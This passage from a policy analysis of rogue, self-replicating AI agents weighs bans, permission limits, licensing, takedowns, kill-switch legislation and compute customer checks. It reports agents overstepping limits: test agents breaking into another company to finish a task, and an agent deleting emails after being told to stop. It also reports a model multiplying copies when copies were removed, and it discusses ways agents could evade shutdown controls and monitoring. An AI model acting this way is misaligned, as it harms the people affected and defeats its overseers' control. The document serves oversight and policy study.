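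One benefit of product bans is that they remove insecure installations. More than 15,000 of the installations in ASTELD's count had known flaws that could let an outsider take control of them. These machines are good targets for a rogue agent looking for resources, because they already have an agent on them, often with access to somebody's accounts. Removing them therefore slows growth a little, at the fourth link in the chain of causes, even if none of their agents would have gone rogue by itself.

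### Limiting what an agent may do

In Common Dreams, Tsipursky proposes regulating authority instead of intelligence, because permissions are easier to verify. His proposed controls include isolated environments, restricted credentials, human approval for high-impact actions, strict logs, limits on how fast an agent can act, and a working shutdown mechanism. He also wants evaluators to check whether agents seek extra privileges or conceal what they are doing.

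Such limits work better for some powers than for others, depending mostly on whether someone other than the agent's owner can refuse.

Payments are the easiest to control because each one goes through a bank or card company, which could require a person to confirm any purchase above a certain sum. Mitchell and colleagues noted in early 2025 that technology companies were holding back agents that buy things on their own, since an agent connected to a bank account could empty it.

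Credentials are fairly easy to limit when a company issues them to an agent openly, because the company can restrict what they allow and revoke them. They are much harder to limit when an agent uses its owner's login. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent working through an ordinary screen can delete files or use a stored credit card just as its owner would, without setting off any alarm. Stolen credentials are harder still to limit, and the July agents used ones they had found on the internet.

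Whoever runs a network controls access to it, which is useful in an office or a data centre. But at home, the person who runs the agent usually runs the network too.

Code execution is the hardest to limit, because it happens on a machine that its owner controls and running code is what computers are for. Checking the software in advance is only a limited help. *After the Party* found tens of thousands of OpenClaw skills with signs that they run system commands and use the network. The security scanners caught only about 22% to 61% of what the study's reference audit flagged.

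One power can also lead to another. An agent that can run code and reach the network may be able to get credentials, and with credentials it may be able to get money. So it is clear which permissions an agent has only when it starts. Security researchers worry most about one combination, which one of them called the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, contact with the outside world, and exposure to content from strangers. A stranger can hide instructions in an email, and the agent may follow them and send the data out. A rule could let people give an agent any two of these powers but not all three, which would restrict users less than banning any one of them completely.

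Limits on an agent's authority work best when the bank, cloud company or website applies them, because they don't depend on the owner's cooperation. A rogue agent has no cooperative owner, so a rule addressed only to owners can't do much about it. Limits applied by these companies can still displace activity to a bank or host that doesn't check, which is a real weakness, but finding one is more work than ignoring a rule at home.

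### The Stop Rogue AI Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, announced a bill along these lines in September 2026. The Stop Rogue AI Act would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for technical standards, to write standards for finding and controlling agents. Josh Gottheimer's office's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026) describes what they would cover. An organisation should be able to:

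- keep a continuous inventory of every agent on its systems;
- verify who built and who operates each one, without relying on the vendor's word;
- monitor agents in real time for data theft, hidden instructions and behaviour outside approved limits;
- allow, deny or revoke an agent's access at any moment.

Sabin (2026), in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, adds that the standards should provide for tamper-proof logs. NIST would have a year after enactment to write the standards, which would be voluntary for most organisations. Federal agencies and contractors bidding for new government work would have to apply them when buying and deploying agents.

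Most organisations could ignore the bill's standards, so Gottheimer overstates its reach when he says it "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country" (quoted in IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*, 2026). The scheme he describes is also closer to a number plate, which identifies a vehicle and its owner. A driver's licence requires a test, and the bill's published outline includes none for the person who runs the agent.

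The bill acts mainly on the fourth and fifth links of the chain, where agents obtain access and persist. An organisation with a list of its authorised agents can treat any other agent as an intruder, and one that can revoke access can stop an intruder sooner. In the population model, the bill increases removal and reduces growth, but only on networks that follow the standards. It does not change how models acquire a tendency to overstep their task.

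The standards might have made a difference at OpenAI in July, because real-time monitoring for agents outside their limits could have raised the alarm days earlier. But OpenAI would have been free to ignore them, except perhaps as a government contractor. Even then, the duties concern agents that a contractor buys or deploys, and may not extend to an internal test. The benefit at Hugging Face is less clear. An agent that breaks in from outside won't register itself, and it can pass for an ordinary program or a person. Identity checks work only if a site turns away everything that can't prove what it is, which would also exclude many legitimate visitors.

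Lawler presents the bill as an alternative to slowing AI down. IANS quotes him as saying that "a pause is not a safeguard" and that state moratoriums on AI infrastructure do nothing to list the agents already on a hospital's network. He is right that moratoriums don't produce this list, but the list doesn't affect what the next model can do, so the two measures aren't substitutes.

### Licensing the people who run agents

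A licence for hobbyists would go further than a number plate, because people would have to qualify before they ran an agent. None of the American bills discussed here proposes this. Besides the Stop Rogue AI Act, they include a bill from Senator Mark Warner under which independent bodies would vet companies that sell agents. They also include the draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Cybersecurity Dive reports would require audits and risk reports from frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Bills not covered here may propose licensing hobbyists, but the analysis below considers the general idea rather than the text of a bill.

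A government would first have to choose what to license. If it licensed running an agent, it could most easily enforce the rule through companies that sell access to closed models, which could ask for a licence number before opening an account. Someone using a downloaded model doesn't need such an account. Inspectors could scan for exposed machines, as the Ollama researchers did, and then ask internet providers who was behind each address, but they would find mostly careless owners and few who were determined to avoid detection.

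A licence for modifying models would target people who retrain an open model, for instance to remove its refusals. Retraining happens on private hardware and leaves no outside trace until somebody uploads the result. Platforms that host models could require uploaders to hold a licence, but people can also share files directly.

*Owning hardware* is easier to check, since chips are physical goods that shops sell, but it is hard to decide where to set the threshold. Qwen3.6-27B, the model that spread across four countries in Air and colleagues' demonstration, has 27 billion parameters. Compressed to four bits each, they take up about 13.5 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end gaming graphics card, though the compressed model may perform somewhat worse. A threshold low enough to cover such cards would require a great many gamers to apply for a licence.

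An exam would also probably achieve little. Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to delete and to wait for her approval. According to Shepherd, it deleted them in bulk, kept going when she told it to stop, and halted only after she ran to her computer and killed the process. She would presumably pass any licensing exam. Licence conditions would help more, such as a requirement to run agents in an isolated environment with an off switch that the agent can't override.

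Licensing is also limited by how many owners apply. Suppose that each of 500,000 hobbyist agents has a one in 100,000 chance per month of starting a rogue agent that persists. On average, that gives five new ones a month. If licensed owners are a tenth as likely to start one, but a fifth of owners never apply, the total falls to 1.4 a month, with 0.4 from licensed owners and 1 from unlicensed owners. Making the licence stricter would do little about the unlicensed owners, who now account for most of the risk, and might persuade more people not to apply. Anyone who wants to start an outbreak on purpose will stay outside the scheme anyway.

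### Laboratories, hobbyists and the lag of open models

The 2026 incidents are strong evidence against starting with hobbyists. OpenAI staff launched the agents that attacked Hugging Face. In September, ten members of the House of Representatives wrote to their leaders that "OpenAI is not alone", citing disclosures by Anthropic and Meta about agents that left test environments and hacked other organisations. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards* summarises the letter. Licensing private individuals would have prevented none of these corporate incidents. The known incidents involving individuals are much smaller, such as those involving Yue's inbox and the OpenClaw user whose agent sent hundreds of unwanted messages.

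Some of that contrast may come from differences in record-keeping. Outside investigators read OpenAI's logs, but nobody reads the logs, if any exist, of agents in people's homes. Still, victims would have noticed an attack as large as the one in July whoever had launched it, so the difference in severity is probably real.

Laboratories may not remain the source of outbreaks. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, reported in May 2026 that open models trail closed ones by only months. If that continues, people at home could soon download something comparable to the model behind the July attack, without OpenAI's monitoring, and there are far more of them than there are laboratories. On this view, laboratories produced the first outbreak because they had the strongest models first, and careless individuals may well start later ones.

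This is a serious argument, with two qualifications. A lag in general ability may differ from a lag in hacking or self-replication, although the open models weren't far behind in Air and colleagues' experiment. And OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once, which no hobbyist could afford. The number launched matters less for copies in the wild, since a population that grows faster than responders can shrink it can start from a single copy.

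For the same reason, licences become less useful as models improve. Once growth exceeds removal, cutting the seeding rate only delays the population from reaching a given large size. The delay is roughly the natural logarithm of the factor by which seeding is cut, divided by the gap between growth and removal. In the example above, licensing cut seeding from 5 to 1.4 a month. The resulting delay is a little over six months if growth exceeds removal by 0.2 a month, but only about five and a half weeks if the gap is 1. The argument from the lag therefore supports worrying about hobbyists more strongly than it supports licensing them.

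### Checking a model before its weights are published

The same worry is a reason to act earlier, when a developer decides whether to publish a model. There are few such developers, they are easy to find, and each model is published only once. A regulator who stops the release of a dangerous model doesn't have to find the people who would have downloaded it.

US government review of frontier models is so far voluntary. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 asks agencies to set up a framework through which developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order rules out using the framework for mandatory licensing or preclearance. Gottheimer and Lawler's American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would make reviews compulsory, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.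 Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before first releasing them and before deploying substantially modified versions. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deployment, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

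The bill covers releases in general, but a check matters most for open weights, because nobody can withdraw them if the reviewers make a mistake.

Such a check would have to go beyond an ordinary safety test and examine the model as a stranger could modify it, with its refusals trained away and no protective software around it. OpenAI found that its models can be far less prone to compromise infrastructure inside the ordinary ChatGPT harness, so a reviewer who tested only that version could approve weights that behave very differently on a home computer. The review would also have to cover self-replication, which MeriTalk's description doesn't list among the dangers, although it presumably includes the hacking that self-replication relies on.

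A check before release would not have stopped the July attack, because the model behind most of that activity had never been released. It also would not affect weights that people already have. An American law binds a foreign developer only if that developer wants to do business in the United States, and the Qwen models in Air and colleagues' experiment come from Alibaba, in China. Gottheimer's separate China FIREWALL Act would keep Chinese open-weight models off US government devices and out of software that agencies buy, but a hobbyist could still download one.

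Open weights let outside researchers study a model directly, and let a hospital use one without sending patients' data to another company. A reviewer who blocks a release takes these benefits away from everyone, including the great majority who would have done no harm. The best argument for a licence is that careful users keep their access. But regulators would have to enforce a licence on hundreds of thousands of people for as long as the file exists, whereas they would have to enforce a check on only a few developers each time they publish. If open weights are the main source of the next outbreak, the check is more promising, provided that the countries where developers publish adopt it.

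## Takedown campaigns and emergency shutdown orders

A government can respond to running rogue agents with a takedown or an emergency shutdown order. A takedown is a coordinated operation to find the agents and cut off their servers, accounts, money or model access. An emergency shutdown order legally requires the company that controls the model to switch the agents off. An order can achieve most of what a takedown would if the agents run on the developer's own servers, but there is nobody to serve it on if copies are scattered across hijacked machines.

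### The steps of a takedown

A takedown starts when somebody notices the agents. A developer has the best chance of noticing them because it can log every request its model handles, although OpenAI still took 11 days to notice in July. The owners of hijacked machines each see only a small part of the outbreak, such as an unfamiliar program or a graphics card working at full load. Somebody has to combine their reports before anyone can tell that a hundred break-ins belong to one outbreak.

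Responders then have to work out whose agents they are. In July, this took four days from when Hugging Face disclosed its break-in. Until then, the only company able to switch the agents off didn't know they were its own. When copies are in the wild, responders may learn which model they run on, but this doesn't help much if the model is open.

Responders next need the legal authority to act. A developer needs no permission to stop its own model, and a cloud company can usually suspend a customer who breaks its terms. Police generally need a court's approval to seize a server or to change anything on a private computer. If the machine is abroad, they also need that country's help. Formal requests between governments often take months, whereas a model in Air and colleagues' demonstration reached four countries in under three hours.

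Cutting the agents off works best if it happens everywhere at once, because otherwise those that remain have time to move. How hard this is depends on where the model itself runs:

- Agents that send requests to a closed model stop when the developer revokes their access, even if the rest of their software sits on a thousand hijacked machines.
- Copies that carry their own weights keep going until someone disconnects each machine.
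- Frozen bank accounts can starve copies that rent their computers, but copies on hijacked machines don't pay rent.

Cleaning up a machine takes longer than disconnecting it. A disconnected machine may still have the model on its disk, and the agent may have stolen passwords that work elsewhere. The owner has to delete the copy, change the passwords and repair the flaw that let the agent in. Investigators will also want to keep some copies as evidence, and someone has to store them safely.

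Finally, responders have to watch for the agents' return, indefinitely if the model is open. If it is closed, they can stop once the developer has fixed or retired it and is sure that nobody stole the weights.

### Results from botnets and DDoS-for-hire services

No government has had to take down a self-sustaining population of agents, so the closest evidence comes from takedowns of botnets and DDoS-for-hire services. A botnet is a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely. A DDoS-for-hire service, or "booter", lets customers pay to knock a website offline by flooding it with traffic.

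Emotet was one of the largest botnets in the world, and it infected about 1.6 million computers in the ten months before its takedown. In January 2021, police from eight countries jointly seized its control servers and redirected the infected computers to servers of their own. They then used the botnet's own update system to send a file that removed Emotet from victims' machines in April. In November, Emotet's operators rebuilt it with the help of TrickBot, a separate botnet that Emotet had helped to spread. The clean-up file had not removed TrickBot's infections.

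Several studies of police action against booters measured the attacks themselves. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) combined five years of attack records with the booters' own usage figures, and used a regression to estimate how far attacks fell below the expected number after each police action. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues, 2019) studied one of the same actions using traffic from a large internet exchange and two internet providers. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu and colleagues, 2025) examined a later international campaign using attack records, visits to the seized websites and conversations among booter users.

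| Operation | Size of the drop | Time to recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Emotet seizure, January 2021 | Whole botnet offline | About 10 months |
| Closure of a forum's booter market, October 2016 | Attacks fell worldwide | 13 weeks |
| FBI seizure of 15 booter sites, December 2018 | About a third (Collier and colleagues) | At least 10 weeks |
| First wave of an international campaign, December 2022 | 20–40% | At most 6 weeks |
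| Second wave, May 2023 | Little or none | Sites back in a median of 2 days |

The estimate for December 2018 is disputed. Kopp and colleagues found less traffic going to the machines that booters use to amplify attacks, but no significant fall in the traffic that reached victims. The two studies measured different things in different places, so both may be right about their own data. Still, the drop of a third is less certain than it appears in the table.

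The later campaign was bigger, but its effect was shorter. More than half of the sites in the first wave came back, typically within a day, and all of the sites in the second wave did. The returning sites struggled to win back visitors, and traffic to their new addresses was 80–90% lower. Some operators gave up. Collier and colleagues found that broad operations were more effective than seizing a single site, and that the broad operation in December 2018 permanently changed the structure of the market.

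None of these operations removed the conditions behind the crime, since the software, the demand and most of the people remained. Emotet's return is particularly discouraging because responders had done nearly everything right, including the clean-up.

### Where the comparison fails

Rogue agents would be harder to remove than botnets. Computers infected by the Emotet botnet received commands from a set of servers, so police could disable the network by seizing those servers. A self-replicating agent carries its own model and can act without outside commands. Police could also clean the machines Emotet had infected through an update system that the criminals had built. Agent copies with no common controller might lack such a system.

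Part of the effect on booters probably came from fear, because Vu and colleagues found that users felt less safe after the campaign. An agent can't go to prison, though a person who launched it can. Agents may also react to removal as it happens. In Liu and colleagues' shutdown test, removing copies led Claude Sonnet 4 to make more of them than it otherwise did. If the same happens in real outbreaks, a slow takedown could make copies multiply faster.

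In another respect, rogue agents should be easier to take down than Emotet, because a capable model needs suitable chips and fewer machines have them. Emotet could run on any office computer.

The recovery times in the table show that even a well-run takedown tends to bring relief for weeks or months, and that how long it lasts depends on whether someone still has the means and a reason to start again. The times aren't forecasts for AI agents. To restart agents, someone needs a file of weights, and it is much easier to keep a spare copy of that file than of a criminal business.

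### When nobody knows whose agents they are

Attribution matters even more when governments suspect one another. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise at the research organisation RAND in which players had to respond to rogue agents without knowing at first what they were facing. The players acted as senior American officials who advise the president. RAND ran the two-hour exercise four times from spring 2025, with different players each time.

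In the first turn, players learned that a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. There were similar attacks around the world, and nobody knew who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, players learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. Their motives were unknown, and they did not communicate.

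The players' choices in the first turn depended on whom they suspected. Players who suspected China saw an act of war and wanted a forceful response, including moves to forestall Chinese action around Taiwan. Those who suspected terrorists wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. Those who suspected a rogue agent wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks before it spread further. These responses conflict, because a country can hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking it for close cooperation. A wrong guess could waste time and might also make an enemy of a government whose help the takedown needs.

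Players also looked for steps that made sense whoever was behind the attack. They settled on strengthening defences for critical infrastructure and military systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. These are all symptom-level responses, but they can begin before anyone identifies the attacker.

In all four runs, players wanted to shut down selected systems rather than everything, but they doubted that the government could do this. It has no good list of which machines are where, private companies run most of them, and many come from abroad. Some players suggested physical switches inside the machines, because an agent that controls the software could disable a software switch. Two groups raised concerns about security and civil rights if such switches became widespread. In the second turn, players wanted to attack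 the agents directly but didn't know how, and their ideas ranged from isolating one data centre to using electromagnetic weapons.

The exercise is better evidence of how officials might think than of what would work. RAND wrote the scenario so that the agents had already spread almost everywhere, which partly explains the players' pessimism about responding. The 50 players were 33 analysts and 17 current or former officials, 11 of whom played in the same run. But the dependence on attribution came up in every run, and a mild real example of the same problem occurred in July.

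### Three extreme options

If ordinary takedowns fail, a government might consider measures that would reach every copy in the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three that the United States might be able to carry out quickly and alone. Vermeer, who also worked on the RAND exercise, assumes an AI system that has spread globally and threatens catastrophe, because no lesser threat would justify the damage these measures would cause.

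The first option is to explode nuclear warheads high in the atmosphere or in space. The explosion sends out an electromagnetic pulse, which creates sudden high voltages in wires and can destroy electronics. The pulse peaks at about 50,000 volts per metre, which would put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna. But ordinary buildings weaken the pulse. A windowless building with metal siding reduces the field tenfold, and data centres may offer good protection too.

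Coverage is also limited, since one explosion produces a field close to full strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Vermeer estimates that covering the mainland United States would take 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150, with pauses for the atmosphere to recover. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake the explosions for the start of a nuclear war. The pulse might also do more harm to people, who need the power grid to fight back, than to an AI system with shielded machines and backups. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all the necessary conditions would hold.

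The second option is to shut down the internet, so that copies can't spread or coordinate. Vermeer considers three ways to do it:

- **Withdraw the routes.** Networks constantly tell one another which addresses they can reach. If all the largest networks withdrew these announcements together, most of the internet would become unreachable. But many of those networks are outside the United States, and monitoring systems might reverse the change automatically.
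- **Switch off the address book.** The domain name system translates website names into numerical addresses, and 12 organisations run the 13 servers at its root. Nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. However, other computers keep copies of the records, so most lookups would fail only after about a day. An AI system could also use the numerical addresses directly.
- **Disconnect the cables.** Closing the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points, along with key groups of undersea cables, would probably disrupt most traffic. There are more than 1,000 exchange points and 600 existing or planned cables, though, plus satellites and private links, so some routes would survive.

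Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI system. People would still have to find and delete every copy, and organise this without the internet.

The third option is to fight the rogue AI with other software. "Digital vermin" would spread to the same machines and use up the computing power it needs, while a "hunter/killer AI" would find and delete its copies. Vermeer considers this approach more likely to work than the other two, but nobody has built such a tool. A hunter may need to be loosely controlled to beat an opponent that has no such limits, and it might then get out of control itself. However, it could have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue system would have to use whatever machines it could find.

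Vermeer concludes that prevention matters most because the available tools probably wouldn't work, but this conclusion applies only to the worst case. He deliberately left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, which he expects to be the better choice when responders know where the agents are. He also notes that planning with other countries in advance would give governments options they don't have when acting alone.

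### The AI Kill Switch Act

Having the developer switch off a model is far less drastic, but no American law requires developers to be able to do it. To change this, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. By late November the bill was still in committee, although Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the year's session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

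One print of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. Its drafters therefore had most of the text ready before they could have known about the break-in, which may explain why the bill suits that incident so poorly. Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026) nevertheless describes the bill as a direct response to recent incidents, including OpenAI's.

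Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the act would require companies to keep the ability to stop their own systems. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could order companies to use that ability, but officials would not have a switch of their own.

A system counts as "covered technology" if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A company must comply if it operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. DHS would update both definitions every year.

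A covered company would have to be able to stop its model from running, cut off all users or particular accounts, and shut the system down completely. DHS would also consider requiring gentler steps, such as slowing the model or disabling one of its abilities. The company would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning about it. Incidents include:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut down;
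- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage;
- a system hiding its abilities or actions from monitoring;
- "loss of control", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Once DHS decides that an incident has occurred, it can order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. The company must preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where possible, and confirm that it has complied. The company can ask DHS to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order stays in force meanwhile. It can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court.

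Fines could reach $2 million a day for ordinary violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. A company that only just meets the revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the larger fine would be nearly 15 times its daily revenue from that system. For a company that earns $50 billion a year, the same fine would be about 15% of daily revenue. DHS can impose fines only after giving notice and the chance of a hearing, so the threat of a lawsuit by the attorney general might matter more in a fast-moving emergency.

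Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the government could use such a law quickly enough against break-ins. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he also warns of a "false baseline of safety", in which companies do what the law requires and stop competing to do better. His doubt about speed is convincing, because an order comes only after an incident. His worry about the baseline is weaker for this duty, because a company either can stop its model or can't, and it is hard to see what competition the law would discourage.

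### Would the bill have covered July?

It might not have, because the model behind most of the July activity was unreleased and the break-in began during a test.

The first gap matters less than it seems. Broadband Breakfast reports that covered systems are those a company offers to others, but the bill's text applies that condition to the company rather than to each system. Once OpenAI qualifies through any of its commercial models, the duties extend to every system it has that passes the $100 million test, released or not. OpenAI almost certainly earned enough from its older models in 2025 to qualify. The break-in also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, which was not a pre-release model. But the bill would not cover a laboratory that sells nothing and keeps its only model for internal use, however capable that model is.

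The second is much more serious. A covered incident must take place "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and loss of control has the same exclusion. ExploitGym was clearly a structured test, and OpenAI could argue that everything its agents did while trying to pass it was part of the test. DHS could reply that Hugging Face's servers were never part of any test, and that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment. OpenAI would then respond that the bill attaches no such condition to "other structured testing". A court might decide either way. DHS could not settle the matter by regulation, because it can update the definitions that cover companies and technology but not those that cover incidents.

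Even without this exclusion, lawyers could argue about whether the agents had an unintended goal. Thierer describes the July incident as a case in which a system "was directed to do something, and then did it". OpenAI wanted the agents to find the flag, but not to break into another company to do so. The bill's examples of loss of control include a system that alters its safety restrictions without permission, which probably fits the incident better than an unintended goal does.

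Even if the bill applied, an order would have come too late. The attack on Hugging Face had wound down before anyone knew whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI then stopped the runs itself and went public well within the 15 days. An order might have helped if OpenAI had refused to act.

The reporting duty might have done more, because it could have applied in May. That month an agent reached the internet during training, and a team at OpenAI noticed. Training isn't obviously "structured testing", so this could have been a covered incident even if the July incident was not, though it is debatable whether a single agent getting online counts as loss of control. A report would then have been due by the middle of June, about three weeks before the July tests. A report to DHS would not by itself have reached the staff who rebuilt the shared service in July, but somebody would have had to write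 it, and a question from DHS might have prompted OpenAI to look for other agents doing the same.

The exclusion makes sense because developers deliberately provoke bad behaviour in tests and should not have to report each instance as an emergency. With a simple amendment, Congress could limit it to conduct that never reaches a system outside the test environment.

### Who should be able to order a stop

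The government has already forced a developer to withdraw a model without a new law. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) reports that officials had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic cut off every customer to be sure of complying, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and access returned the next day.

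No agents had gone rogue in that case, but it showed that a developer can withdraw a hosted model from all its customers very quickly. It also showed that an order aimed at some users can cut off everyone if the company can't separate the users it has to block from the rest. An order about customers' access would have had no effect in July, when OpenAI's own staff were running the agents.

Anthropic has since argued that such decisions belong in court, though the three documents that set out its position don't quite agree. Its June framework for regulating advanced AI (Anthropic, 2026) describes several ways to block dangerous models and presents court enforcement as one possible safeguard against abuse. Under that option, an agency would have to sue to obtain a remedy. If a catastrophe were imminent, the agency could impose a temporary remedy itself, which would lapse unless a court upheld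 it.

In a 15 October letter to California Governor Gavin Newsom, Anthropic recommended letting officials ask a court to block a model that poses a serious risk. A spokesperson confirmed the letter was authentic, according to CNA's *Anthropic tells California governor courts should be able to block risky AI*.

The third document, a draft federal bill, would limit the government most. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Anthropic confirmed it was circulating the draft. The details come from a copy Politico obtained. To halt a model, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed an imminent danger of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring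 more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon, or a model evading its developer's controls. No other agency could halt a model on its own. The press accounts mention no temporary remedy like the one in the June framework.

Involving judges would make political misuse less likely, and such misuse is a reasonable concern for a company that had just lost access to its customers for almost three weeks. Courts can also act within hours in an emergency. But the thresholds would have been hard to meet in July. On the first day of the attack, officials would have had to show that agents that had so far broken into a couple of companies were about to do a billion dollars' worth of damage. The attack wound down the next day. Anthropic also has an interest in a high threshold, since the law would apply to it.

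The October letter opposes any duty to build switches that shut down whole models. Anthropic prefers to disable a single agent or cut off one customer, which it considers more effective. That makes sense when the developer knows which agents are at fault, and it lets everyone else keep using the model. In July, about 700 agents out of tens of thousands were taking part in the attack, and OpenAI didn't know which ones. Identifying them would have meant reading their logs while the attack continued. A developer in that position needs to stop everything first and identify the agents at fault afterwards, so it is better to have both kinds of switch, as the Kill Switch Act would require.

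Any shutdown switch also has to work when agents are trying to get around it. Agents could interfere with a model's shutdown controls if those controls are on a network like the OpenAI network that agents broke into in July. Players in RAND's exercise had the same worry about software switches.

### When a shutdown order reaches the cause

A shutdown order that stops the current agents but lets the developer restart the same model a week later is a symptom-level response, because it raises the removal rate only while it is in force. If the order also halts the model that produced the agents, that model can't produce more of them.

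OpenAI did something like this voluntarily in July when it quarantined the research model's weights and delayed its frontier training runs. The Kill Switch Act would let DHS order the quarantine. The power to stop a model from running has no exception for internal use, so it should cover tests and research as well as customer use. But the bill doesn't mention training, set a minimum duration for a shutdown, or attach conditions to restarting. A developer could comply fully, train a successor in the same way, and end up with a model that has the same tendency to probe off-limits systems.

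To address the cause, an order would have to keep the model off until the developer had found and changed whatever produced the behaviour, and it would have to cover other models from the same training. OpenAI traced the behaviour to a particular run, which suggests that such a condition is workable, at least sometimes. The FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill with its own emergency order, would need a similar condition.

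How much a shutdown order achieves depends on what the underlying risk is. If capabilities are advancing faster than alignment, halting one model helps only until another laboratory trains something similar. If agents have too much authority, the order could require tighter permissions and better isolation before a restart, which would address the cause directly, but only at the company under the order. If the danger comes from open weights, an order can address the cause only if it takes effect before anyone publishes or steals the weights.

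## Customer checks by compute providers

Model copies that nobody responsible controls still need chips to run on. Some copies will hijack machines, but others may rent them from companies, which can check who the customer is and refuse service. A compute know-your-customer (KYC) rule makes those checks compulsory. The idea comes from banking, where many countries require banks to vet their customers and report suspicious transactions.

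### How a check works

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) sets out a detailed design for such checks in the United States. Suppose a start-up asks a cloud company for several thousand AI chips for three months. The cloud company bills by the chip-hour, so it can easily estimate how many calculations the job will involve. If the total is above a threshold, the full check begins.

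The start-up has to provide proof of incorporation, its registered address and the names of its directors. It also has to name its beneficial owners, the people who control the company in practice or own at least a quarter of it. Without this step, a customer could hide behind a shell company. The provider checks the answers against government registers, and asks what the computing power is for and whether the start-up will sublet any of it.

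The provider then compares the start-up with the government's profile of a high-risk customer. Warning signs might include unclear funding, an owner on a sanctions list, or a request for far more computing power than today's best models need. The provider reports any match to the government and refuses customers the law bars. It keeps records of approvals and refusals. It also continues to monitor usage, because a customer that said it would only run a model might start training one.

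Egan and Heim consider customer checks by compute providers more precise than controls on chip sales. A provider can end a rental at any time, but nobody can recall a chip after exporting it.

### Two purposes that need different thresholds

A government might want such a rule to act on the fourth link in the chain of causes by denying rogue agents rented computing power. It might also want to know who is training very large models, which concerns the first link. Egan and Heim designed their scheme for training and mostly left aside the computing power used to run models. In a footnote on rogue AI, they imagine a model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks more computing power to copy itself. They want providers to make sure that whoever rents the chips is a legitimate legal entity.

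Their threshold is too high for that. They suggest starting at the amount of computation used to train models such as GPT-4, which only a handful of models had reached in 2023. Outside estimates for GPT-4 are around 2 × 10²⁵ operations. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 750 of them running at 40% of their top speed would take about two years to reach the threshold. A rogue population could use all 750 chips for that long without having to provide a certificate of incorporation.

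A model that can copy itself, such as Qwen3.6-27B, may need only one graphics card, so a threshold low enough to catch a single rogue copy would also cover almost everyone who rents that kind of card. Egan and Heim reject checks on all AI computing because such checks would burden the industry and produce too much information to be useful. Banks deal with a similar problem by identifying every customer but investigating only the riskier ones in depth, and a rule for compute providers could require the same.

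Monitoring usage also works better for detecting large training runs than for detecting rogue agents. The number of chips, how they are networked and how long they run often let a provider guess that a customer is training a large model. But a thousand rogue agents would probably look to the provider much like a thousand customer-service agents, so a rule against rogue agents has to rely mainly on checking customers' identities.

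### The cloud rule proposed in 2024

The American government first pursued identity checks because of human hackers. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) traces the effort to an order that President Trump signed in January 2021, after hackers linked to Russia broke into government networks in the SolarWinds attack. The order required the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers. Industry objected and the work stalled. President Biden's order on AI in October 2023 revived it and added reporting requirements for the training of large models.

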